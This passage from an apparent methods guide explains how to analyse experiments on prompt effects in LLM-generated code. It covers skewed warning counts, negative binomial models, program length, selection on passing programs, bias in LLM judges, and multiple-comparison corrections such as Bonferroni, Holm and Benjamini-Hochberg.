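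The data from the main experiment could support broader analyses than the comparison of 27.2% with 19%. "Based in Tibet" appears in 12 contexts, or 3,000 requests, so an analysis could check whether the trigger raises the rate of vulnerable code in all 12 or only a few. The design also includes about 20 versions that mention an organisation or a setting, such as a retail company or a healthcare provider, without any political addition. The spread of their rates would show how much an ordinary irrelevant remark changes the result, and a political trigger would stand out only if its rate fell outside that spread.

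## How should warning counts, program length and failed programs be handled?

The calculations so far treated warnings per 100 lines as normally distributed, but real quality metrics rarely are. Most programs may have no warnings of a given kind while a few have dozens, and a judge's ratings can't go below 1 or above 5. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that language models wrote from the same descriptions. The human Python functions averaged 12.8 lines with a standard deviation of 15.4, which is only possible if many were short and a few were very long.

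When data are this skewed, the share of functions with a finding and the total number of findings can favour different groups. At least one analyser finding appeared in 35.3% of ChatGPT's Java functions and 34.3% of the human ones. But the human functions had 25% more findings in total, because the ones with any findings tended to have more of them.

Rare findings can also be mostly false alarms. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment on instruction files for coding agents, in which automatic checkers raised 31 findings in 168 finished changes (11, 6 and 14 under the three conditions). The author read all 31 without knowing which condition each came from, and every one was a false alarm.

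A warning count of zero does not mean that a program has no faults. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers generally flagged only 4% to 6% of the working programs that failed security tests, although one tool reached 32% on one model's back-end applications.

### Three ways to test a difference in counts

The simplest analysis is still the t-test on task averages, which estimates the difference in the average number of warnings. The counts for individual programs need not be normally distributed, as long as the average of the 40 task differences is roughly normal. Averaging tends to make it so unless a few tasks dominate. If the description changes the count on only one of the 40 tasks, the estimate is exactly one standard error from zero, however large the change, so it can't be significant.

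Rank tests replace the values with their order, so a program with 60 warnings counts no more than one with 20 if both are above all the others. The Mann-Whitney test compares two separate samples, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works on paired differences. Researchers often report them with Cliff's delta, an effect size defined as

**δ = P(throwaway program has more warnings) − P(throwaway program has fewer)**

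for a randomly chosen program from each condition. It runs from −1 to 1. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) uses the customary labels, which call a delta below 0.147 in size negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium and anything else large.

These labels can mislead. Suppose the throwaway description leaves 95% of programs unchanged and adds ten warnings to each of the other 5%. The average rises by 0.5 warnings per program, but Cliff's delta is at most about 0.05, which is labelled "negligible" even if those few programs are the ones that matter. Delta also depends on which programs the researcher compares. For the difference of 0.15 warnings per 100 lines in the example experiment, delta is about 0.04 if she compares programs from any two tasks and 0.08 if she compares programs for the same task. Because the programs share tasks,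 the signed-rank test on the 40 task differences is better than the Mann-Whitney test, though the signed-rank test assumes that those differences are roughly symmetric around their centre.

A third approach models the counts directly. The Poisson distribution, the simplest one for counts, has a variance equal to its mean, and software counts usually vary more than that. The negative binomial distribution adds a parameter θ for the extra spread:

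- The variance is μ + μ²/θ, where μ is the mean.
- The probability of a zero is (θ / (θ + μ))^θ.

*The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability* (2026) used this distribution for counts of software changes after checks showed more spread than a Poisson model allows. A common alternative is to take logarithms and run an ordinary t-test, but this fails when counts are small (*Negative binomial regression and inference using a pre-trained transformer*, 2025).

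Program length enters such a model as an offset, a term whose coefficient the researcher fixes at 1 instead of estimating it. With the symbols of the mixed-effects model from the previous section,

**log(expected warnings) = log(lines / 100) + β₀ + Tₜ + (β₁ + Sₜ) × x**

Moving the offset to the left-hand side shows that the model describes warnings per 100 lines. The effect is a ratio, exp(β₁). If the production programs have 5.00 warnings per 100 lines and the throwaway programs have 5.15, the ratio is 1.03, so the throwaway programs have 3% more warnings for the same amount of code.

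| Analysis | What it estimates | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on task averages | Difference in average warnings | Independent tasks, none of which dominates |
| Signed-rank test, with Cliff's delta | Which condition tends to rank higher | Independent tasks with symmetric differences |
| Negative binomial mixed model with an offset | Ratio of warnings per line | The assumed distribution fits, and warnings grow in proportion to length |

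For 40 tasks and a main metric that is rarely zero, the t-test on task averages is a good default because its result is in units a programmer understands. The negative binomial model is more useful for rare warnings. Some tasks may be unable to produce a given warning, such as a sorting task checked against a rule about database queries. A zero-inflated model, such as the one in the software package *QuantileMix* (2026), separately estimates the probability that a task cannot produce the warning.

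Ratings from 1 to 5 can be analyzed with the same t-test or signed-rank test, but no test can detect an improvement on a task where every program already scores 5.

### Computing power by simulation

The sample-size formula still works for counts if the researcher knows the variances, but it doesn't show how the skew affects the test. A simulation does. Suppose another of her 12 metrics is the number of security warnings per program, and she wants to detect a rise of half. She can write a short program that does the following:

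1. For each of the 40 tasks, draw an average number of warnings under the production description. Here it comes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, so most tasks have low averages and a few have high ones.
2. Multiply each average by 1.5 to get the average under the throwaway description.
3. Draw ten counts per task and condition from a negative binomial distribution with these averages and θ = 1.
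4. Run the planned analysis and note whether the p-value is below 0.05.
5. Repeat everything 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to about one percentage point.

With these settings, about 72% of the production programs have no security warnings, and about one in 70 has five or more. The average difference is 0.25 warnings per program with a standard error of 0.094, so a t-test has about 75% power under the normal approximation. A simulated power far from 75% would suggest a mistake in the code or a strong effect of the skew.

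She should also run the simulation with a multiplier of 1.0 in the second step, so that the description has no effect. About 5% of the results should then be significant. If 12% are, the analysis is unsuitable for these data, even if its power is high. Running all three analyses on the same simulated data is a fairer way to choose between them than trying each on the real results. If the description may change program length, she should add a step that draws the lengths too.

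### Longer programs and more warnings

A confounder is something that differs between two groups and distorts their comparison. Researchers often treat program length as a confounder because longer programs contain more code that an analyser can flag. But the prompt can also change the length, so length may be part of the prompt's effect. Whether to adjust for length therefore depends on the research question.

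Suppose the production description leads to programs of 120 lines with 6 warnings, and the throwaway description to programs of 60 lines with 4 warnings. The throwaway programs have a third fewer warnings each, but 6.7 per 100 lines instead of 5.0. Warnings per program matter to a developer who has to clear them all, while warnings per line matter to someone who wants to know whether the model writes each line less carefully. Reporting only one measure would be incomplete, because the two differ on which description does better.

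Dividing by length does not make programs fully comparable. A warning about a missing description at the top of a file appears at most once, so its rate per line falls as the file grows, even if coding habits stay the same. A researcher can test whether warning counts grow in proportion to length by estimating the coefficient of log length instead of fixing it at 1.

Some metrics depend on program length in ways that aren't obvious. The Maintainability Index, for example, is calculated from a program's length, branching and vocabulary, and it goes up when any of these goes down. Improta and colleagues tested models whose functions were about half as long as the human ones and scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. They treat this advantage with caution because shorter code automatically raises the index. They suspect that the models' code was short partly because it left out error handling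 and unusual cases.

There are also two ways to average a rate. If one program has 4 warnings in 20 lines and another has 10 in 200, their rates are 20 and 5 per 100 lines, which average 12.5. Dividing the total warnings by the total lines gives 6.4 per 100 lines. The first method, used in the example experiment, gives each program equal weight, while the second gives each line equal weight. A description that changes only short programs will have a larger effect on the first average.

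### A profile of 65,663 programs

The choice between raw and length-adjusted counts changes the results of one of the largest studies of generated code. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) collected Python programs by 73 models for up to 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. They took the first of ten available programs for each model and problem, which left 65,663 after filtering. They measured these with two static analysers, Pylint and SonarQube, and with Radon, which measures structure and length. They analysed all the programs and then only those that passed the tests, and calculated rates by dividing total findings by total lines of code.

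Harder problems led to longer programs with more findings. But among correct programs, the number of Pylint findings per 100 lines fell from easy to hard problems for all ten models that Huang and colleagues tabulate. Four of them show the range:

| Model (correct programs only) | Findings per program, easy | Findings per program, hard | Findings per 100 lines, easy | Findings per 100 lines, hard |
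|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 (High) | 6.4 | 9.7 | 52 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 13.9 | 46 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 5.7 | 12.4 | 58 | 45 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 16.0 | 59.4 | 131 | 127 |

Adjusting for program length can also reverse a ranking. On hard problems, Claude Opus 4 had fewer findings per program than Qwen3-235B but more per 100 lines, because its correct programs averaged 27 lines and Qwen's averaged 41. Length does not explain every difference between models, since OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had by far the most findings by either measure.

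Across the whole data set, programs that passed their tests were longer than those that failed, with a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues. Huang and colleagues suggest that some failed programs were short because they were incomplete. They tabulate rates per 100 lines only for correct programs, but dividing each model's average findings by its average length gives the same measure for all its programs:

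| Model (hard problems) | Findings per program, all | Findings per program, correct | Findings per 100 lines, all | Findings per 100 lines, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 8.0 | 10.2 | 31 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 | 16.0 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 30 | 32 |

Dropping the failed programs raises Mistral-Large's raw warning count by 29% and lowers Gemini's by 12%, but warnings per line hardly change. Mistral-Large's correct programs were longer than its average program, while Gemini's were shorter. This may be because weaker models fail with unfinished code, and stronger ones fail mainly on the problems that need the longest programs.

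The study describes differences between models and does not test a prompt. It has only one program per model and problem, and contest problems offer few chances for security mistakes. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 models on HumanEval, the tendency for correct programs to be longer was less consistent.

### When only passing programs count

Many researchers score quality only on programs that pass their tests, since tidy code that doesn't work is of little use. If the prompt affects which programs pass, this selection can create a spurious difference in quality.

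Suppose that half of the 40 tasks are easy and half are hard. Programs for easy tasks always have 3 warnings per 100 lines and programs for hard tasks always have 7, whatever the description. The throwaway description only makes the model fail more often on hard tasks:

| | Production service | Throwaway script |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-task programs that pass (of 200) | 180 | 180 |
| Hard-task programs that pass (of 200) | 120 | 40 |
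| Average warnings per 100 lines, all programs | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average warnings per 100 lines, passing programs | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Among passing programs, the throwaway code appears to have about a fifth fewer warnings, although the description did not change the warnings in any program. More tasks and generations would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. If a trial measures quality of life after a year, only the survivors have a score, and a treatment that keeps sicker patients alive can appear to lower quality of life. *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, by Zehavi and Nevo (2021), explains that comparing survivors does not estimate a causal effect, even in a randomised trial, because some patients who survived with the treatment would have died without it. With programs, however, an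 analyser can usually score the failures too, which leaves the researcher with four options.

**Scoring every program** keeps the groups comparable and describes what the model produces. However, programs that are empty or can't be parsed can appear secure, because the security analyser can't find anything in them. In the C data of Improta and colleagues, 16% of the programs from Qwen2.5-Coder were of this kind, which accounts for part of that model's good security record.

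**Researchers can compare only tasks solved under both conditions.** Comparing within each task removes the false difference in the table above. But this restriction narrows the claim to easier tasks, and which tasks qualify depends partly on luck. A task with a 10% pass rate has a 65% chance of at least one pass in ten generations.

Selection can also occur within a task. Suppose the model attempts a task with a simple approach that has 4 warnings per 100 lines half of the time, and with a thorough one that has 8 the other half. If both approaches pass under the production description, passing programs average 6 warnings per 100 lines. If only the thorough approach passes under the throwaway description, they average 8. The averages differ even though the description again changed only which programs passed.

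Researchers can report a **joint outcome** by counting the programs that both pass their tests and meet a quality standard. Security benchmarks already do this. Kadam's review describes two such measures, func-sec@k and sec_pass@k, and notes that a program that does nothing is trivially secure. One study in the review found that many techniques for making code secure more than halved the share of programs that were both working and secure.

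A joint outcome mixes the effect on passing with the effect on quality, and the result depends on the quality standard chosen. In the table above, with a limit of 5 warnings per 100 lines, 45% of programs succeed under each description. With a limit of 8, 75% and 55% succeed.

**Calculate bounds.** The remaining option is to ask about the attempts that would pass under either description, which correspond to the patients who would survive under either treatment. Nobody can identify them individually, but the data limit what their average could be. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the limits for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a program has any warnings. Take 100 attempts under each description:

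- Under the production description, 80 pass, and 32 of those have a warning (40%).
- Under the throwaway description, 60 pass, and 27 of those have a warning (45%).
- Assume that any attempt that passes under the throwaway description would also pass under the production one. Then 60 of the 80 production passes belong to the group of interest, and 20 do not.
- If all 20 of the others have a warning, the group has 12 among its 60 production programs (20%). If none do, it has 32 (53%).

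The effect of the throwaway description on this group therefore lies between 45 − 53 = −8 and 45 − 20 = +25 percentage points. The simple comparison of passing programs gives +5 points. These bounds don't account for sampling error, and dropping the assumption in the third step would widen them. Yang and Ding (2018) acknowledge in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* that many such bounds are too wide to be useful. The bounds are most informative when the pass rates are high and similar.

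Kadam recommends reporting quality both for all programs and for correct ones. In a prompt experiment, it makes sense to base the main claim on all programs or on a joint outcome, and to report the pass rate under each condition beside any result for passing programs. Similar pass rates are reassuring, but different kinds of program may still have passed under each condition.

### When another model does the scoring

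Analysers can't measure everything, so many researchers ask a language model to rate each program. These ratings contain two kinds of error, and averaging reduces only one of them.

A judge with random error gives the same program different ratings on different occasions, which acts like additional generation noise. If a rating had the same standard deviations as the example's main metric, and each judgment added random error with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error for tasks of this kind would rise from 0.085 to 0.111. Judging every program twice would reduce it to 0.099. Judging 20 different programs once each would reduce it to 0.085 with the same number of judgments, so it is better to judge new programs when they are easy to generate. Running time also has random error. One study in Kadam's review found that physical time varied by 12% between runs, while the number of processor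 instructions varied by 0.03%.

Bias, meaning an error that a judge repeats, distorts a comparison when it differs between conditions. If a judge rates every program half a point too high, the half point cancels when one condition's average is subtracted from the other's. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), model judges rated the same Python code more favourably when it had longer variable names, even though the names were random letters. If the production description leads to longer names, its programs will get higher ratings whether or not they are better. A comment such as "quick throwaway script" could also reveal the condition to the judge, which might affect its rating.

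The effect is easy to calculate for yes-or-no verdicts. Let θ be the true share of acceptable programs, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts an acceptable program, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an unacceptable one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that the judge accepts as

**p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)**

If q₁ and q₀ are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7, which reduces power but does not create a difference where none exists.

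Suppose that 60% of programs are acceptable under both descriptions, but the judge accepts only 80% of the good throwaway programs, because they use shorter names, and 90% of the good production programs. If it also accepts 20% of the bad programs in each condition, it will accept 56% of the throwaway programs and 62% of the production ones. With 400 independent programs per condition, this false gap of 6 points is 1.7 standard errors from zero. With 4,000, it is 5.5 standard errors from zero, so generating more programs makes the researcher more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

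Fiedler found an equally clear case in real data, where the model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers.

Judges of code can be just as easy to sway. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept pairs of code samples fixed and changed only the instructions to the judge. Adding a distracting remark cut one judge's accuracy at choosing the better set of tests from 77% to 63%. On one readability benchmark in Kadam's review, judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings in Java and 0.02 in Python.

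Human ratings of a random sample of programs can reveal such a bias and help correct it. The sample must include both conditions, and the raters should not know which is which. In Fiedler's biology example, applying a single correction to both models made the error worse, giving an estimate of 33 points behind. A method that used separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the gap, at 14.9 points. A single accuracy figure, such as the 91% that CrowdStrike reported for its judge, therefore can't show whether a difference between prompts is real. The researcher needs the judge's error rates under each condition and should use a different metric if those rates differ a lot.

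## What happens when many quality metrics are tested at once?

The researcher in the example experiment has 12 metrics, and every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Suppose the throwaway description affects none of the metrics and she tests each at the 0.05 level. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 12 correctly find nothing is 0.95¹², or 54%. The familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, is therefore

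**1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%**

On average, she will get 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 false positives per experiment, even if the tests are not independent.

Many studies run far more than 12 tests. If she repeats the experiment with three models and four programming languages, she has 144 tests and can expect about seven false positives. The count multiplies again if she splits the warnings by code smell (a pattern that suggests poor design, such as a very long function), splits the tasks into subgroups, or compares several prompts with each other. K prompts form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the count that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives for models. For each metric, five prompts make ten comparisons, and a study of 66 techniques has 2,145 possible comparisons.

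### Four corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose a second run of the example experiment gives these p-values for the 12 metrics, from smallest to largest: 0.001, 0.0044, 0.011, 0.014, 0.021, 0.030, 0.045, 0.12, 0.24, 0.38, 0.61 and 0.83. Seven are below 0.05. Several methods can correct for the number of tests, and they differ in what they guarantee.

The **Bonferroni** method divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at or below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances, so this threshold keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%, however the metrics are related. Only the p-value of 0.001 passes, and 0.0044 narrowly fails.

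Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the threshold can be relaxed after each success. The **Holm** method takes the p-values in order, starting with the smallest:

1. Compare 0.001 with 0.05/12 = 0.0042. It passes.
2. Eleven tests remain, so compare 0.0044 with 0.05/11 = 0.0045. It passes.
3. Ten remain, so compare 0.011 with 0.05/10 = 0.005. It fails, and the method stops.

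Two results are significant. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's and again holds under any dependence. To see why, suppose the description has no effect on five of the 12 metrics. The chance that at least one of these five has a p-value of 0.05/5 or less is at most 5%. If none does, the method can't make a false discovery, because when it first reaches one of the five, all five are still in the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/5.

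Holm recommended always using his method instead of Bonferroni's because it never detects fewer effects. In his example of ten tests, with four true null hypotheses, four very large effects and two moderate ones, the probability of detecting both moderate effects was 0.44 with Bonferroni's method and 0.57 with Holm's. But the improvement does not extend to confidence intervals. For the intervals to contain the true values for all 12 metrics in 95% of repeats, the researcher must still use Bonferroni's wider intervals. The interval for the main metric would extend 0.24 warnings per 100 lines on each side of the estimate, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary interval.

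The **Benjamini-Hochberg** method has a different aim. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argue that one false positive among many correct findings may not damage the overall conclusion, so researchers should limit the share of false positives instead. If V is the number of false positives and R the number of significant results, then

**false discovery rate = average of V/R over repeats of the experiment**

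where V/R counts as 0 if nothing is significant. The method compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/12, finds the largest i that passes, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here the fourth p-value, 0.014, is below 0.0167. The fifth, 0.021, is just above 0.0208, and all later ones fail too, so four results are significant. If the sixth had been 0.024 instead of 0.030, it would have passed its own threshold of 0.025, and the fifth would have become significant with it.

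These thresholds keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to at most 5%. If the researcher declares every p-value up to 0.014 significant, she should expect at most 12 × 0.014 = 0.17 false positives, which is 4.2% of her four results. Raising the cutoff to 0.021 increases the estimate to 0.25 false positives among five results, or 5.04%, which is just over the limit.

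| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0054 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0081 |
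| 7 | 0.045 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 | 0.0094 |
| **Significant results** | **7 uncorrected** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **1** |

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their method limits the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) introduced the **Benjamini-Yekutieli** method, which limits it under any dependence. For 12 tests, this method divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1. On these data, only the smallest p-value passes, so the method finds fewer significant results than Holm's method, even though Holm's gives a stronger guarantee.

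The choice between the two error rates can change a practical conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial in which 421 heart-attack patients received one of two clot-dissolving treatments. The reported death rate was lower with one treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095, but this was one of 15 related comparisons. The difference was not significant at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, but it was significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, where its threshold was 0.013 because it had the fourth-smallest p-value.

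A false discovery rate of 5% applies to the significant results as a group, so an individual result doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being real. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that 77 of 166 tests remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and notes that the procedure can't identify which of the 77 are false. Results with p-values near the threshold are generally less secure than those with p-values far below it. If no effect is real, every discovery is false, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

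Software makes the corrections easy to apply. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that compares every pair of models and applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to all the comparisons, including those the user does not plan to report. In a test on published scores for nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so he could not pair the models' answers to each question. A paired analysis might have separated more of the models.

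The library can calculate p-values by random relabelling, but running many tests requires more relabellings. With 1,000 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. Bonferroni's method would raise this to 0.14 across 144 tests, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. The researcher would need at least 2,879 relabellings, and preferably many more.

A correction also can't fix p-values that are wrong to begin with. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects 16 results with both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, but notes that no adjustment changes what a test is testing. If the researcher treats her 400 pairs of programs as independent, and the 12 metrics are unrelated, her familywise error rate for tasks of this kind is about 17% even after a Bonferroni correction.

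### When metrics rise and fall together

Code metrics overlap, so a chance increase in a program's length tends to raise its complexity and number of warnings too. The relevant correlation is between the differences in each metric rather than between the metrics' raw values. The researcher can calculate it from her 40 task differences, and it will be high if the tasks with the largest increases in length also have the largest increases in warnings.

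The table gives the consequences for 12 metrics when every pair has the same correlation and the description affects none of them.

| Correlation between metrics | Familywise error rate without correction | Familywise error rate with Bonferroni | p-value threshold that would give exactly 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 4.9% | 0.0043 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.8% | 0.0057 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 2.2% | 0.0106 |

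As the correlation between metrics grows, fewer experiments have any false positives, but those that do have more of them. The average is still 0.6 false positives per experiment, so at a correlation of 0.8, the 19% of experiments with any have about three each. A researcher who sees length, complexity and warnings all reach significance may treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, when one chance difference could have moved all three.

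Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when metrics overlap, but they are stricter than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists Bonferroni among the habits that suit AI evaluation poorly, because comparisons on the same items are strongly dependent.

Whether Benjamini-Hochberg works for dependent tests is less clear. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it does under a form of positive dependence, in which a high value of one test statistic makes high values of the others more likely. This covers many one-sided tests. For two-sided tests, like those in the example, their proof needs stronger assumptions, and they left open how widely the method holds. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* relies on positive dependence, which it considers plausible because its tests share questions and a starting model. The same argument is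 reasonable for overlapping code metrics, but it is not a proof. Benjamini-Yekutieli is the safe alternative, but it greatly reduces power.

Overlap between metrics creates another problem for Benjamini-Hochberg, because adding a redundant metric with a low p-value can make weaker results significant. Suppose the researcher's p-value of 0.001 is for program length in lines, and she adds length in characters, with a p-value of 0.0001. There are now 13 tests, and the p-value of 0.021 moves from fifth to sixth place, where the threshold is 0.05 × 6/13 = 0.023. That result becomes significant although nothing about its metric has changed. Researchers should therefore remove near-duplicate metrics before the analysis.

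The permutation test that relabels whole tasks also works for many metrics at once, and it uses their correlation instead of ignoring it:

1. For each metric, divide the average of the 40 task differences by its standard error. Call the result t.
2. For each task, randomly keep or swap the labels on all 20 programs. A swap reverses the sign of all 12 differences for that task.
3. Recalculate the 12 values of t and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
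4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. The corrected p-value of a metric is the share of relabellings whose largest t is at least as big as the metric's real t.

Each program keeps all of its metric values when its label changes, so metrics that are correlated in the real data stay correlated in the relabelled data. If two metrics are nearly identical, including the second hardly raises the largest t, so the threshold for significance hardly rises either.

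The resampling method can also proceed in steps like Holm's, by removing each significant metric and repeating the comparison with the rest. If every pair of metrics in the example had a correlation of 0.8, this stepwise version would find three significant results, one more than Holm's method. It does not always find more. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite an experiment comparing six groups of mice with a control group, in which the stepwise version found three differences, and Holm's method gives the same three.

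### What the corrections cost

At the 0.05 level, the sample-size formula contains (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.8. A Bonferroni correction for 12 metrics raises 1.96 to 2.87 and the square to 13.7, so the researcher needs 75% more tasks for the same power. Detecting a difference of 0.2 warnings per 100 lines with ten generations would take 100 tasks instead of 57. If she stays with 40 tasks, power falls from 65% to 30%.

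The number of tasks required rises slowly after that, with a correction for 144 tests needing only about 42% more tasks than a correction for 12. Using the correlation also reduces the number required. The threshold for a correlation of 0.8 in the table above requires 47% more tasks than a single test, compared with 75% more under Bonferroni.

Benjamini-Hochberg loses the least power when many effects are real, because each detected effect relaxes the thresholds for the others. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 real effects of four sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of them on average and Benjamini-Hochberg detected 65%. If the description affects only one metric, the gain over Bonferroni is small.

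### Ways to run fewer tests

The simplest way to handle many metrics is to avoid needing a correction. MPOG (2025), a medical research consortium, suggests that researchers with many outcomes may prefer to choose one primary outcome or a global measure instead of adjusting p-values.

If the researcher names warnings per 100 lines as her primary metric before she sees the data, she can test it at the full 0.05 level. She can still report the other 11 metrics, but as secondary results with less weight. However, she may choose the wrong primary metric. A description that leaves warnings unchanged but doubles the running time would count as having no effect on the primary metric. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that in medicine the advertised benefits of a treatment often come from the secondary outcomes, which brings back the multiple-comparisons problem that naming a primary outcome was meant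 to solve.

She could instead combine the metrics into a composite index by putting them on a common scale, reversing the sign of those where a higher value is better, and averaging them. This works well when the description improves or worsens all the metrics together. If it worsens all 12 equally relative to their noise, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, testing the index takes only 54% as many tasks as testing a single metric. But if it affects only one metric, testing the index takes about 78 times as many tasks as testing that metric alone.

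A composite can also hide effects completely. If the throwaway description leads to simpler code with more security warnings, the gain and the loss may cancel out, and the index will show no effect. The choice of metrics also sets the weights, so an index with five measures of size and one of security mostly measures size.

**A joint test.** Hotelling's test asks whether any of the 12 average differences is non-zero. Its statistic is

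**T² = n × d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄**

where n is the number of tasks, d̄ is the list of 12 average differences, and S holds their variances and covariances across tasks. Opposite effects do not cancel here, because the formula in effect squares them. But a significant result establishes only that the description changes something. As Benjamini and Yekutieli stress for tests of this kind, it does not allow the researcher to point to particular metrics.

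A joint test also spreads its power over all 12 metrics. If the description affects only one of them and the metrics are unrelated, the joint test needs more than twice as many tasks as a test of that metric alone. Evidence for Action, a US programme that funds health research, warns that starting with a joint test can make researchers less likely to find the specific difference they had reason to expect. The calculation also becomes unstable when one metric can be almost entirely calculated from the others, as the Maintainability Index can.

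**Ordered hypotheses.** The researcher can rank her metrics in advance and test each at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first that is not significant. The familywise error rate stays at 5% because she can get a false positive only if the first unaffected metric in the list tests significant. The order matters. If the first three metrics have p-values of 0.014, 0.030 and 0.24, she must stop at the third, even if the fourth has 0.001. This design suits a short list in which the later metrics matter only if the earlier effects are real.

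For the example experiment, a primary metric is the best choice if the researcher has a specific prediction about warnings. If she only expects the throwaway description to make the code worse in some way, the permutation test over all 12 metrics loses some power, but she can still use it to identify which metrics changed.

### What counts as a family

Every correction depends on which tests the researcher groups together. If she runs the experiment on three models, she could treat all 36 tests as one family or each model's 12 tests as a separate family. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0014 in the first case and 0.0042 in the second.

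Published studies differ in which tests they correct together. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* corrects all 166 tests as one family, on the grounds that the false discovery rate is a property of everything the paper reports. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, corrects separately within each model. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) corrects within each group of simultaneous tests.

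The choice of family, meaning the set of tests corrected together, can greatly change the number of significant results. Benjamini and Yekutieli give the example of a 1979 study of low-level lead exposure, which compared children with higher and lower lead levels on 35 measures in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and language and reaction times. A familywise correction within each group left six significant effects. Critics argued that all 35 measures should be corrected together, which left only two. The Benjamini-Hochberg method gave nine either way. It is often less sensitive to the choice of family because its thresholds depend on the proportion of small p-values, not only on the number of tests.

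No formula defines a family of tests, but a useful rule is to include every test that could have produced the main finding. If the researcher would have announced "throwaway prompts degrade code" after a significant result on any metric from any model, all 36 tests belong in one family. If she makes a separate claim about each model and reports all three, a separate family for each model is defensible. Lin advises fixing the plan for multiple tests at the design stage, since it is easy to justify a smaller family after seeing the results.

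The best-known argument about corrections in research on code quality concerned a 2014 study by Ray and colleagues, which associated 11 of 17 programming languages with more or fewer bug fixes in 729 GitHub projects. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and objected that 16 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a familywise error rate of 56%. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the Bonferroni correction was too conservative and that controlling the false discovery rate was more appropriate. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), the response from Berger's team, quotes them as also calling it debatable whether coefficients from a single regression need correction at all.

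After Berger and colleagues cleaned the data, nine languages were significant at the 0.05 level without correction, seven with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. At the 0.01 level, which they used for their conclusions, the two corrections gave different results only for Ruby. Data quality was a more serious problem. Developers who checked a sample found that 36% of the changes labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. Both teams agreed that any effects were small.

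### Whether to correct at all

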